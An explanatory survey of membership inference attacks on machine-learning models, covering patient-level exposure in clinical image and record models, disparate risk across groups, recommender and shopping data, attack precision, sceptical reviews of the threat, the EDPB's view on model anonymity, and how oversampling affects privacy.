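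CIFAR-10 contains 6,000 photographs of each class, so researchers could easily get a better measurement by running the attack on thousands of photographs from the smallest class that no model trained on. A hospital auditing its model of a rare operation would not have thousands of spare records, so it could not verify a false-positive rate of 0.1% for the patients most likely to need that check.

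## Average risk and the risk to one patient

The average risk for a class can hide differences between its patients, just as the average for a dataset hides differences between classes. Researchers measure exposure at four levels, depending on what the membership test has to distinguish.

| Level | What the test has to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Members and non-members, among all records |
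| Group | Members and non-members, among records that share an attribute |
| Record | Models trained with one record and models trained without it |
| Patient | Models trained with all of one person's records and models trained with none of them |

Suppose 1% of records have an AUC of 0.95 and the other 99% have an AUC of 0.5. The mean is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.5045, which an auditor would take for guessing. A strict false-positive rate helps only a little. If a record's two bell curves are equally wide, an AUC of 0.95 means the test finds the record 22% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The average over all records is then 0.32%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Jälkö and colleagues cite a real case from Aerni and colleagues, in which a test with this false-positive rate found one record 99.9% of the time, although the average was 4%.

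Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Disparate Vulnerability* that an average can also hide the risk to a whole group. If a group supplies 5% of the records, and an attack is right 70% of the time for that group and 50% of the time for everyone else, the attack's overall accuracy is 51%.

### A score for each record

Knolle and colleagues, who published one of the first patient-level audits of medical AI in *Nature* in June 2026, give each record the score

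AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

Here μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the converted confidence, log(p/(1−p)), in models trained with the record, and μ_out and σ_out are those for models trained without it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen model trained with the record has a higher converted confidence than a randomly chosen model trained without it. If both confidences follow bell curves, so does their difference, and the formula gives the probability that this difference is positive. For the invented thirty-year-old cataract patient, with μ_in = 3, μ_out = 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the score is Φ(3/√2) = Φ(2.12), or 0.98.

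With 100 models of each kind, the standard error of a record's estimated AUC is about 0.04 if the true AUC is 0.5 and about 0.016 if it is 0.95, so chance alone will not produce a near-perfect score.

The score can still be too high or too low. It measures only whether training on a record raises the model's confidence. If training leaves the mean confidence unchanged but halves its spread, the score is 0.5, while a likelihood-ratio test, which also uses the spread, reaches an AUC of 0.70.

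The score can be too high because the models' training sets all come from one pool of records. The simplest correction that Jälkö and colleagues propose multiplies the number inside Φ by √(1 − N/N₊), where N is the size of the training set and N₊ the size of the pool. When each model trains on half the pool, as in the *Nature* study, a score of 0.95 falls to 0.88, and only records that scored 0.99 or more stay above 0.95. This correction can lower scores too much, as it did on census records, since some of the variation between models comes from randomness in training rather than from the pool. If the attacker knows only the general population, the correct value for a reported 0.95 is probably between 0.88 and 0.95. The simple correction does not change the ranking of the records.

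### Seven clinical datasets

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 224,313 | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 377,110 | 65,379 | The same 14 conditions |
| EMBED (mammograms) | 360,159 | 19,429 | Breast density, in four categories |
| Fitzpatrick 17k (skin photographs) | 16,523 | Unknown | Not a tumour, benign or malignant |
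| FairVision (images of the retina) | 28,542 | 28,542 | Healthy, or one of six diseases or stages |
| PTB-XL (electrocardiograms) | 21,799 | 18,869 | Five diagnostic groups |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (emergency visits) | 418,007 | 201,213 | Whether the hospital admits the patient |

For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models, each on the records of a random half of the patients. To limit overfitting, they penalised large parameters, randomly altered most of the images during training, and kept whichever version of each model did best on unseen data. The models' diagnostic performance came within a few percentage points of published results.

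In their first trials the researchers split the data by record rather than by patient, which understated the risk to patients with several similar records. A model trained without one of a patient's X-rays had often been trained on another, similar one, so it differed little from a model trained with that X-ray.

In every dataset, a small number of patients were highly exposed, although the attack did little better than guessing on the dataset as a whole. Each patient's score is the highest among that patient's records, since finding one record in the training set is enough to show that the patient was in it. But the highest of several scores tends to rise with their number even when no record is exposed. EMBED has about 18 mammograms per patient. If the errors in 18 scores were independent and every true AUC were 0.5, the highest would average about 0.57. That is far below 0.95, but it could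 make a patient with many images look mildly exposed. The score could also understate a patient's risk, because an attacker might do better by combining evidence from several records.

A low membership inference score is weaker evidence that a person's record is safe than a high score is that it is exposed. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that three attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same false-positive rate mostly found different members of the training set, so a person whom one attack misses may be exposed to another.

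### Larger models and larger images

For the skin photographs, Knolle and colleagues report how many patients had a score of 0.95 or more with increasingly powerful models.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Patients scoring 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
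| The same vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

The table is weaker evidence about model size than it appears, because only the first step compares a smaller and a larger network of the same kind. In a dataset of this size, 1 in 10,000 is one or two photographs. The second-to-last step changes to a different kind of network, pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. The last step increases the number of exposed patients a hundredfold, but it uses the same transformer with more detailed images. The "patients" in the table are individual photographs, since the dataset does not record who is in them.

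Exposure also rose with model size on CheXpert, though it was generally lower there. Knolle and colleagues take their results as support for Feldman's argument that accuracy on rare cases requires memorisation, and they call a trade-off between privacy and performance inevitable. The skin results fit that reading, because diagnosis improved as exposure rose. The CheXpert results fit it poorly, because the transformers put patients at greater risk but diagnosed less well than the convolutional networks.

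### Who is among the most exposed

Knolle and colleagues compared groups by taking the 1% of records with the highest scores and checking whether each group's share of them exceeded its share of the whole dataset. If a group's share is 126% higher, a record from that group has a 2.26% chance of being in the top 1%, which is 2.26 times the chance for the average record.

| Dataset | Group | Change in share | Chance of being in the top 1% |
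|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | Patients on Medicaid | +126% | 2.3% |
| | Black patients | +31% | 1.3% |
| | Patients with cancer | +18% | 1.2% |
| Mammograms | Findings suspicious of cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |
| | Extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |
| | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% | 1.9% |
| | Benign findings | +60% | 1.6% |

(Medicaid is the American public insurance for people with low incomes.)

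Even among the suspicious mammograms, about 87% are outside the most exposed 1%. The comparison is also purely relative. Every dataset has a most exposed 1%, however safe its records are, so the table does not show how likely an attack on a Medicaid patient's record is to succeed.

These results concern different kinds of unrepresentativeness. The mammography models predicted breast density, so extremely dense and almost entirely fatty breasts are rare classes. The models were not given tumour findings as labels, so women with suspicious findings are a small group spread across the density classes, and many of their images are probably odd records too. Medicaid patients, Black patients and cancer patients are groups spread across the emergency model's two outcomes, admission and discharge. None of the results concerns under-sampling, because the researchers compared each group's share of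 exposed records with its share of the dataset. They call a group underrepresented when it supplies few of the records, even if it is just as small in the population.

Group size explains only part of the pattern. To combine the comparisons, Knolle and colleagues calculated (O − E)/√E for each group, where O is the number of its records in the top 1% and E is the number expected from its share of the data. Large positive values occurred mostly in groups with less than 20% of the records, but the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate. Small groups also have more room to be over-represented. A group with 80% of the records can exceed its expected share of the top 1% by at most a quarter, while a group with 2% could reach fifty times its expected share.

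The significance tests also call for some caution, because they treat records as independent, and the many mammograms of one woman are not independent. The researchers warn that the differences between racial groups in the mammography data may reflect differences in breast density.

### When two groups differ

Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, worked out when one group is more exposed than another. Their attacker knows which group a record belongs to and sees some output of the model, such as its loss. Any rule the attacker uses to flag records will flag some share of the group's members and some share of its non-members. The best possible attacker's advantage is the largest difference any rule can achieve between those two shares, called the total variation distance. Two groups are equally exposed to such an attacker only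 if this distance is the same for both.

A group's generalisation gap can be zero even when the losses of its training records differ from those of new records. In an invented example, every training record in a group has a loss of 0.2. Among new records from the group, nine in ten have a loss of 0.1 and one in ten has a loss of 1.1. The average is 0.2 in both cases, so the gap shows no overfitting, but anyone who sees a loss of exactly 0.2 can tell that the record was used in training.

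Group size does not appear in this condition, so being small does not by itself make a group exposed. It does make exposure harder to measure. Kulynych and colleagues show that applying existing attacks naively to small groups can overestimate the differences between groups. Suppose a model classifies half of a group's records correctly, among members and non-members alike, so its answers carry no information about membership. An auditor tests ten members and ten non-members, tries flagging either the correctly classified records or the misclassified ones as members, and reports whichever works better. The reported advantage will average about 18 percentage points, compared with about two if the auditor tests a thousand of each.

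The record-level score avoids this problem because its precision depends on the number of models trained, not the size of the group. Counts of records in the top 1% are still noisy for small groups, since only five records from a group of 500 would be expected there.

Kulynych and colleagues used methods suited to small groups and found significant differences in risk between groups in realistic models. They also proved that fairness constraints can remove these differences only for attackers who use limited kinds of information. Differential privacy limits the differences for every attacker, but it can make the model much less accurate.

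### Demographic traces and unusual patients

Models trained on chest X-rays often pick up a patient's sex, age and race. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested whether the patients whose demographics a model represents most clearly are also the easiest to single out, using two public sets of chest X-rays, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14.

The researchers trained small classifiers on top of three unchanged pretrained image models, 200 at a time for each model, with each classifier trained on half of 10,500 patients. They measured how confidently a simple linear model could predict each patient's sex, age group or race from the pretrained model's representation, and compared that with the patient's exposure. They adjusted for the number of images, the number of findings, the size of the patient's group and how isolated the patient was from similar patients.

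On CheXpert, all 72 correlations were at most 0.035 in size and passed a test for being practically zero. On the second dataset, six of the 28 correlations failed that test, all involving age. In each of the six, patients whose age was easier to recover were slightly less exposed. Removing the demographic information that a linear model could recover left exposure almost unchanged, although more flexible models could still recover sex almost perfectly.

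The capacity of the classifier and the length of training mattered far more. These are the CheXpert results with RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on X-rays:

| Classifier | Passes over the data | Diagnostic AUC | Membership AUC, whole dataset | Patients scoring 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30 | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| 8 hidden units | 30 | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0% |
| 64 hidden units | 30 | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.0% |
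| 512 hidden units | 5 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| 512 hidden units | 30 | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

The last two classifiers diagnose equally well, but the longer training raised the share of highly exposed patients from 2.9% to 59.3%. Much of this exposure was avoidable, which is evidence against an inevitable trade-off between diagnostic performance and privacy. RAD-DINO's pretraining data included CheXpert images, so the exact figures may not generalize. On the other dataset, replacing the linear classifier with the largest one raised the share of highly exposed patients from 1.5% to 16.8% and hardly changed diagnostic performance.

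Askari and Golnari also examined scoring patients by their most exposed record. With that score, the number of images a patient had accounted for 19% to 33% of the variation in exposure between patients. When they used the average of a patient's records or one record chosen at random, the figure was 4% or less for all but one classifier, which had 14% with the average and 11% with the random record. Most of the apparent effect of having many images therefore comes from taking the maximum. Some of the effect may still be real if an attacker holds all of a patient's images, because each image is another chance to find an exposed one.

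This criticism does not affect Knolle and colleagues' main results on groups and model size. Their group comparison used scores for individual records, and in the skin dataset each photograph counts as a separate patient, so neither involves a maximum.

The number of images and how unusual the patient was both helped predict exposure. Exposed patients tended to have many findings, rare findings or few similar patients in the data. These traits mostly describe odd records, although a rare finding is also a rare label. But all the factors together explained only 7% to 30% of the variation under the two alternative scores, so most of the difference in exposure between patients remains unexplained.

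These results are also compatible with the group differences in the *Nature* study. Askari and Golnari asked whether exposure rises with how clearly a model represents a patient's race, not whether Black patients are exposed more often. A group whose patients more often have unusual combinations of findings can be over-represented among exposed records even if the model's representation of race plays no part. Askari and Golnari's analysis adjusted for unusualness, so it would remove that kind of difference.

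### Attackers with partial records or a public model

An attacker may know only some of what a hospital recorded. Knolle and colleagues therefore repeated their test on emergency visits with all but 20 of the 64 features blanked out, leaving age, sex, main complaints and vital signs such as temperature and heart rate. For the electrocardiograms, they kept only one of the twelve signals. Exposure generally fell, but some patients still had high scores. These patients must be unusual even in the remaining data.

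The researchers also attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR. They used a single public model, trained on Spanish X-rays, as their reference and did not need a graphics processor. They tested each model on 25,000 X-rays from its own dataset, counted as members, and 25,000 from the other dataset, counted as non-members. The AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

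These figures show that the attack takes few resources, but not how much of its success comes from memorisation. CheXpert comes from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, and a model may be more confident about any X-ray from the hospital that supplied its training data. The attack might then classify a new Stanford patient as a member even though their X-ray was never in the training set. Testing the models on held-out X-rays from the same hospitals would separate the two explanations.

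### Private training when patients have several records

Knolle and colleagues trained differentially private models on the electrocardiograms and the mammograms. As they strengthened the guarantee by lowering ε, patients' exposure fell. But at ε = 1, some patients had scores above the theoretical limit.

The guarantee still held, because it covered single records and these patients had contributed several. If δ is negligible, ε = 1 limits the AUC for one record to e/(1 + e), or 0.73. Adding or removing a patient with two records changes the training set twice, so the patient's guarantee is only ε = 2 and the limit rises to 0.88. The researchers used the exact distribution of the noise, which gives lower limits, but the reasoning is the same. They propose calculating the guarantee for whole patients. Otherwise, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record is weakest for the patients with the most records,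 who in a hospital are often the sickest.

Federated learning, in which several hospitals train a model together without pooling their records, does not protect against these attacks, because an attacker needs only the finished model.

### Models that generate records or answer questions

Some newer medical models predict the next entry in a patient's history instead of choosing from a short list of classes. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, EHRMamba2, which was trained on coded health records from a Boston hospital. The researchers gave it the start of a patient's record from the training data and let it continue. The more codes they supplied, the closer the continuation came to the real record, but the closest matches were mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results. The model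 also produced rare codes less often than they occurred in the data.

They then removed any mention of a sensitive condition and checked whether the model would supply it in more than 30% of its continuations. The model never did so when given only a patient's age. With 50 codes, it did so for 202 patients when the condition was mental illness, and 72% of those predictions were correct.

A model can make a correct prediction without having memorized the patient's record. The model predicted HIV for one patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable inference. Its prediction of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old is harder to explain, because the prompt included little more than a history of falls. To investigate such cases, the researchers changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction disappeared. That test is ambiguous because some conditions are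 more common at certain ages. Retraining the model without the patient's record would give a clearer answer, but none of the six tests included this step.

Two of the checks covered unrepresentative patients. The first used patients with a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data. Prompting the model with the patient's age and the rare code produced two worrying results, but the codes were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, which already imply the sensitive conditions being tested for. The second check used patients over 85, a small group with about 5% of the data, and found no suspicious predictions. Most of the sensitive conditions were much rarer at that age, so there was less to find. A membership test on 10,000 records from the training and test sets found no significant difference between the two sets.

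Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patients' records. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with 10,000 others. A simple loss test had an AUC of 0.539 and identified 1.5% of the training pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text.

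Neither study used reference models or scored individual patients in its membership test. An average AUC of 0.54 therefore does not show whether a few of Llemr's patients are as exposed as the worst cases in the *Nature* study.

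## When learning that someone was in the data does harm: patients and shoppers

Revealing that a patient's record was in the training data does not always harm the patient. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether the record of a woman's hip replacement was used to train the Texas model. To test this, the insurer must submit the record, including her diagnoses, hospital and length of stay. If the test succeeds, the insurer learns only that a developer used a record the insurer already had.

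Membership inference does harm when the attacker already holds enough of the person's record to run the test, the result is reliable enough to act on given how few candidates are members, and membership reveals something the attacker did not know.

### What membership reveals

What membership reveals depends on how the developer chose the training records. Knolle and colleagues think revealing membership may be harmless when the records come from a general population. They give the example of a model, trained only on cancer patients, that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work. An employer might have a patient's same blood results from a check-up, with no mention of cancer, and learn of the cancer by finding out that the patient was in the training data.

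| Training set | What membership adds |
|---|---|
| All hospital stays in a state | Little, since the submitted record already describes a stay |
| Patients in a cancer study | That the person had cancer, even if the submitted record does not mention it |
| Customers of a supermarket | Little, since most people shop at one |
| A pharmacy's regular buyers of diabetes supplies | That the person, or someone they shop for, probably has diabetes |

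The type of shop is only a rough guide to whether learning that someone was in the data does harm. A supermarket could train a model only on customers who had bought infant formula, and being in the data would then suggest a baby in the household.

Detection can do more harm to people who are harder to detect. A patient who had a rare operation may be easy to detect in a statewide file, but the usual tests require the model's confidence in that operation, so the attacker generally has to know about it already. A patient with an ordinary record in a cancer study is harder to detect, but detection would reveal more, because being in the study suggests that the patient has cancer.

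### What the attacker must already know

An insurer or a hospital employee might have the details needed to test whether a hospital stay was in the training data, but a neighbour probably would not. Fewer details can be enough for unusual patients, since some emergency patients remained exposed when Knolle and colleagues blanked out all but basic clinical information.

Outsiders can learn about some purchases more easily, from a receipt or a post online, and a few purchases can single a person out. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, using data without names or account numbers. They picked four of a person's payments at random and searched for everyone who matched on shop and day. No one else matched for 90% of people. Knowing the approximate price as well raised the share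 singled out by 22% on average.

Even when the researchers blurred each payment to a 15-day period, a cluster of 350 shops and a rough price, ten payments singled out more than 80% of people, though four singled out fewer than 15%. With exact shops and days, four payments singled out 93% of women and 89% of men, and 93% of people with high incomes and 88% of those with low incomes. How people divided their time among shops best distinguished these groups.

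These figures describe searches in the payment records themselves, which a trained model does not release. The 2017 shopping classifier takes as input a list covering 600 products, and four known purchases would leave most of that list unknown. The danger is indirect, in that an attacker could use a few known purchases to find a person's full history in another set of shopping records, such as a leaked loyalty-card file, and then submit that history to the model.

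In *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015) object that the card data probably covered only part of the country's population, so someone unique among the 1.1 million card users may not be unique in the population. They add that outsiders rarely know the date, place and price of several small purchases. For their own measurements, they chose nearly four million discharge records from 2009 that covered every patient of California's hospitals, so that anyone unique in the file was also unique in the population.

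De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, reply that the adapted hospital file is nothing like modern data with many details per person, on which such anonymisation methods fail. They have a point about doubles, which become less likely with each additional purchase the attacker knows. In the card data, seven payments were enough to single out everyone the researchers examined. The objection has more force on the question of whether an attacker can obtain those details.

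### Recommenders and single purchases

Retailers also use purchase histories to train recommender systems, which rank products for each customer. An outsider usually sees only the recommended products, not the probabilities that the tests on classifiers rely on.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, avoided this problem by comparing what the system recommended to a customer with what the customer had bought. They treated a close resemblance as evidence that the customer was a member of the training data. In their experiments, however, the system simply recommended the most popular products to non-members. Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks*, used the same contrast without training any reference models. They checked whether a customer's recommendations looked more like the customer's own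 history or like the general bestsellers.

Such tests may detect only whether someone is a new customer. An established customer can also be a non-member, for example after opting out of data collection. *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore attacks systems that personalise recommendations for everyone and rely on attributes such as age and occupation when a customer has no history. The attacker asks for recommendations twice, once with the customer's history and attributes and once with the attributes alone. If the first list is closer to the history than to the second list, the attacker labels the customer a member.

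On two systems trained on film ratings, this test was right between 75% and 93% of the time. It found between 56% and 99.8% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Two older attacks were right only about half the time, roughly as often as guessing, probably partly because their thresholds were badly placed. At the same 1% false-positive rate, they found up to 25% of members, and a threshold set there would be right up to about 62% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members.

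A customer's recommendations can also resemble their history when they were not in the training data. In the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that two customers with similar tastes may receive similar recommendations when only one of them was in the training data. They recommend that evaluations account for such similarities. They also describe recommenders that put a customer's history into a language model's prompt. Some attacks on these systems reveal whether the history is in the prompt, rather than whether it was in the training data.

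Testing whether the training data included a particular purchase could do more harm than testing whether it included a customer. The attacker picks a customer and a product and tests whether the data included that pair. A reliable positive result reveals the purchase, even if the attacker knew of none of the customer's other purchases. In an example from He and colleagues, a system recommends health care, and a record of HIV treatment is more sensitive than one of flu treatment.

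MINER, an attack by Zhong and colleagues that the survey describes, follows the same reasoning as that example. One part of MINER learns from purchases in their natural proportions, where popular products dominate, and the other learns from a rebalanced set. The attack was accurate for both popular and rare products, but it was weak at low false-positive rates. These results show that rare purchases can be vulnerable, but not that they are more exposed than common ones.

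*RecPS* (He, Gu and Chen, 2025) adapts the likelihood-ratio test to single purchases, using Amazon data on beauty products and digital music as well as film ratings. Each purchase's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the test's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate. A customer's score is the average over all their purchases, which is meant to avoid overstating the risk to frequent shoppers but can badly understate the risk from one purchase. If a test finds one purchase 20% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that purchase scores 5.3. If the customer's 99 other purchases score zero, their average is 0.053, even if the exposed purchase is the one they most want to hide.

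There is little evidence on purchase models in actual use. The 2025 experiments on film ratings and Amazon data used public benchmarks, so they do not establish how much a working shop's recommender leaks. An outsider would also need to obtain another customer's recommendations or scores, which shops normally show only to that customer.

### When most candidates are not members

A strict test can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if members are scarce. Bayes' rule gives

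odds of membership after a positive result = odds before × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate).

A test that finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a member by 100. If half the candidates are members, the odds rise from 1:1 to 100:1, and the precision is 99%. If 1% are members, the odds rise from 1:99 to 100:99, and the precision is about 50%.

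The table adds two real cases, using the true-positive rates Jebreel and colleagues list for the likelihood-ratio test on the purchase and hospital data. All three columns assume a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Members among the candidates | Precision if the test finds 10% of members | Purchases (4.1% found) | Hospital stays (33.2% found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 92% | 82% | 97% |
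| 1% | 50% | 29% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 4% | 25% |

The same correction applies to evidence about one person. The invented likelihood ratio for the thirty-year-old cataract patient was 17. If 1% of candidates were members, the chance that the patient was a member would be only about 15%.

The row that applies depends on which people the attacker is considering. The 10,000 training records made up 15% of the hospital pool and 5% of the shoppers. In a study of 1,000 cancer patients from a city of a million people, a resident picked at random would have a 0.1% chance of being in the data. When membership reveals a rare disease, members therefore tend to be hard to pick out from the general public. An attacker can narrow the search to people seen entering a cancer clinic, but then membership reveals less, because many of them probably have cancer anyway.

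A membership test with poor precision can still do harm. Suppose every member of a training set has cancer, 1% of candidates are members, and 5% of non-members also have cancer. A candidate has about a 6% chance of having cancer before the test, and about a 53% chance after a positive result from a test with 50% precision. The attacker is still unsure whether the person is a member but has learned a great deal about their health.

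### The case that the threat is weak

Jebreel and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that membership inference is a weak privacy threat under realistic conditions. For an attack to be a genuine threat, they require all of the following:

- **Sensitive disclosure.** To reveal a confidential attribute unequivocally, the training data must cover a whole population. Records that match what the attacker knows must not differ in the attribute, and the attacker's knowledge must be plausible.
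- **Little overfitting.** The model's generalisation gap must be at most 10 percentage points.
- **A competitive model.** Its accuracy must be within 5% of the best published result.
- **Reliability.** The attack's precision must be at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members.
- **Reasonable cost.** The attack must not need disproportionate computation. They rate any attack that trains two or more extra models as expensive.

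The demand for data on a whole population leads to a problem called the "membership paradox". If the training data are only a sample, the record that matches a person may belong to somebody else, so the person can plausibly deny any inference drawn from it. But if the data cover everybody, membership is already known, so there is nothing to infer.

The reviewers then examined 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to calculate the gap, ten met the limit on overfitting. Of the 50 with a reported test accuracy, 12 used a competitive model. Sixteen of the 61 were reliable, and eight of the 13 attacks needed substantial resources. No attack met all the requirements for the model, reliability and resource use. The reviewers conclude that the loss of accuracy from strong defences is unjustified, noting that even a 1% drop could have serious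 consequences in diagnosing rare diseases. They also suggest that regulators may be overestimating the risk.

The paradox works well for a statewide hospital file but poorly for a training set whose members all share the secret. If every training patient had cancer, learning that someone was in the set reveals that they had cancer, even if the set holds only a tenth of a city's cancer patients. Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership in a set of HIV or cancer patients would be sensitive. The person could still claim that the matching record was someone else's, which is believable if the attacker knows only an age, a sex and a postcode. The claim is hardly believable if the attacker has a chest X-ray or a long list of purchases, because almost nobody else will have a matching one.

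The demand for unequivocal disclosure is also stricter than another test in the same review, that an attack should significantly shift the attacker's beliefs. The rise from 6% to 53% in the cancer example meets this second test. The reviewers acknowledge that uncertain results may provide leads for further investigation, but stress that people can still deny being in the data. Being able to deny it does little to help someone whose insurer or employer acts on a suspicion without explaining why.

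Their requirement on computation is also questionable, because it compares the attacker's computation with the developer's. Training dozens of reference models may be infeasible for a large image model but easy for a small classifier of hospital stays. The attack by Long and colleagues on handwritten digits met the requirements for the model and for reliability. It failed the one on computation because it used 50 extra models, even though digit classifiers are among the models that take the least computation to train.

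The *Nature* study by Knolle and colleagues found almost perfectly identifiable patients even in accurate models trained to limit overfitting, which weakens the objection that attacks succeed only against poor models. But that finding took 200 models per dataset, and the study did not show that its less demanding attack on two public models could identify anyone with near certainty.

The sceptical case is strongest for ordinary members of broad datasets, such as a supermarket's customers, but the reviewers' advice applies more widely. They tell developers to avoid protections that reduce accuracy unless the training data meet the conditions for unequivocal disclosure, including coverage of a whole population. Taken literally, this would leave a model trained on a sample of cancer patients without such protections, even though learning that someone was in the sample would reveal their diagnosis.

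### When a model counts as anonymous in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous information, so a developer may claim that a trained model is anonymous and falls outside the law. The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues opinions meant to keep national authorities consistent, whether models trained on personal data are always anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board answered that they are not, and that authorities must judge each case.

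A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant, and so is the chance of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Both conditions must hold "for any data subject", considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A low average risk across the dataset is therefore not enough if a few patients are highly exposed.

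The board says that membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios and that developers can test for it. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. Authorities should also consider how unique the training records are, what additional information an attacker could get, and the cost and time involved. Jebreel and colleagues cite the same part of the GDPR when they require an attack to be affordable. The board requires less certainty than they do, since it includes probabilistic extraction and recognises that personal data inferred from a model may be inaccurate.

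The Opinion sets no maximum AUC, minimum precision or assumed share of members, so it does not settle how successful a membership test must be before a model stops being anonymous. Authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use. They can ask for test results and an analysis of the ratio of training records to parameters. If a developer cannot document effective measures, an authority may find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. When the board adopted the Opinion in December 2024, it was planning separate guidelines on anonymisation.

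The board's list of factors for judging anonymity does not include the sensitivity of what membership reveals. A supermarket's model might therefore not count as anonymous even if membership would embarrass nobody. The GDPR would then apply to the model, but that alone would not make it unlawful.

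## Adding, reweighting and synthesising records for small classes

A developer who finds that a small class is badly exposed can change the training records before changing how the model learns from them. Some changes add records from new people, who may resemble those already included, while others only give the existing people more weight.

### Collecting, merging and dropping

Collecting more real cases can improve both accuracy and privacy, because it leaves fewer accidental patterns to fit and, by the square-root law, lowers the attacker's advantage. In experiments with computer-generated records, Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, also found that the subgroup the model classified worst became less exposed when the training set grew and each subgroup kept its share.

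A larger class also puts more people in the data, so an attacker can find more of them even though each patient is safer. By the earlier invented figures for a typical record, the attacker would find about four members of a class of 100 beyond what chance would give, and nearly eight members of a class of 400.

A hospital that cannot find more cases can merge classes, for instance by combining five records of a rare spinal operation with 300 records of more common ones. The label then no longer singles out the five patients, but the model can no longer predict their specific operation. If their diagnoses are also unusual, their records will still be unusual within the larger class. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) tested merging on satellite photographs, combining 62 classes into 16 and then into 4. Average exposure fell as the number of classes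 fell. But in the most exposed group of photographs, the attack found about 6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, regardless of the number of classes.

Dropping a small class, such as a rare operation, from the training data protects its patients completely from membership inference, because none of their records is used in training. But the model will then misclassify every future patient who has that operation. Deleting records can also expose the patients who most resembled the deleted ones, as Carlini and colleagues found with photographs.

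Developers sometimes balance classes by discarding records from the larger ones. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, warn that this can lose valuable information. In the earlier example of 100 classes with an imbalance factor of 100, cutting every class to the size of the smallest would leave about 500 of the 10,000 records. Each person remaining in a large class would then share it with about four others instead of hundreds.

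### Repeating or upweighting a record

The simplest form of oversampling copies the records of a small class until it is as large as the others, but this adds no new people. Suppose a developer includes each of five patients' records 20 times. In the simple classifier that averages each class, the average of the 100 rows is the same as the average of the original five, and each patient still makes up a fifth of it. Removing a patient removes all 20 copies, so the attacker's advantage is the same as with five examples. Copying also preserves accidental patterns. If five customers with one shopping style all happen to buy rice, every copy of their records will include rice too.

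Reweighting multiplies the loss on chosen records by a number greater than one. A record with a weight of 20 adds as much to the total loss as 20 copies of it would, so the reasoning about copied records also applies to reweighted ones.

In a neural network, where classes share parameters, copying or upweighting does change the result. Five records among 10,000 contribute so little to the total loss that training may neglect them, and more weight can correct that. But it also gives each of the five people more influence over the shared parameters. Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, calculate what this does to a privacy guarantee. If a developer adds N copies to a class of n₁ records, spread as evenly as possible, a guarantee of ε becomes

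ε × (⌈N/n₁⌉ + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding up. Bringing a class of five up to 459, the size of the largest class in the earlier example, takes 454 copies. A guarantee of ε = 1 then becomes ε = 92, which is no protection at all. Rosenblatt and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which more oversampling meant more leakage.

The gain in accuracy is uncertain too. The alternative loss functions Hu and colleagues tried sometimes improved accuracy for a small class but did little to protect its privacy. A developer who copies records before setting some aside for testing will also overestimate the gain, because the same patient's record can end up in both the training and test sets, so memorisation will be mistaken for accuracy.

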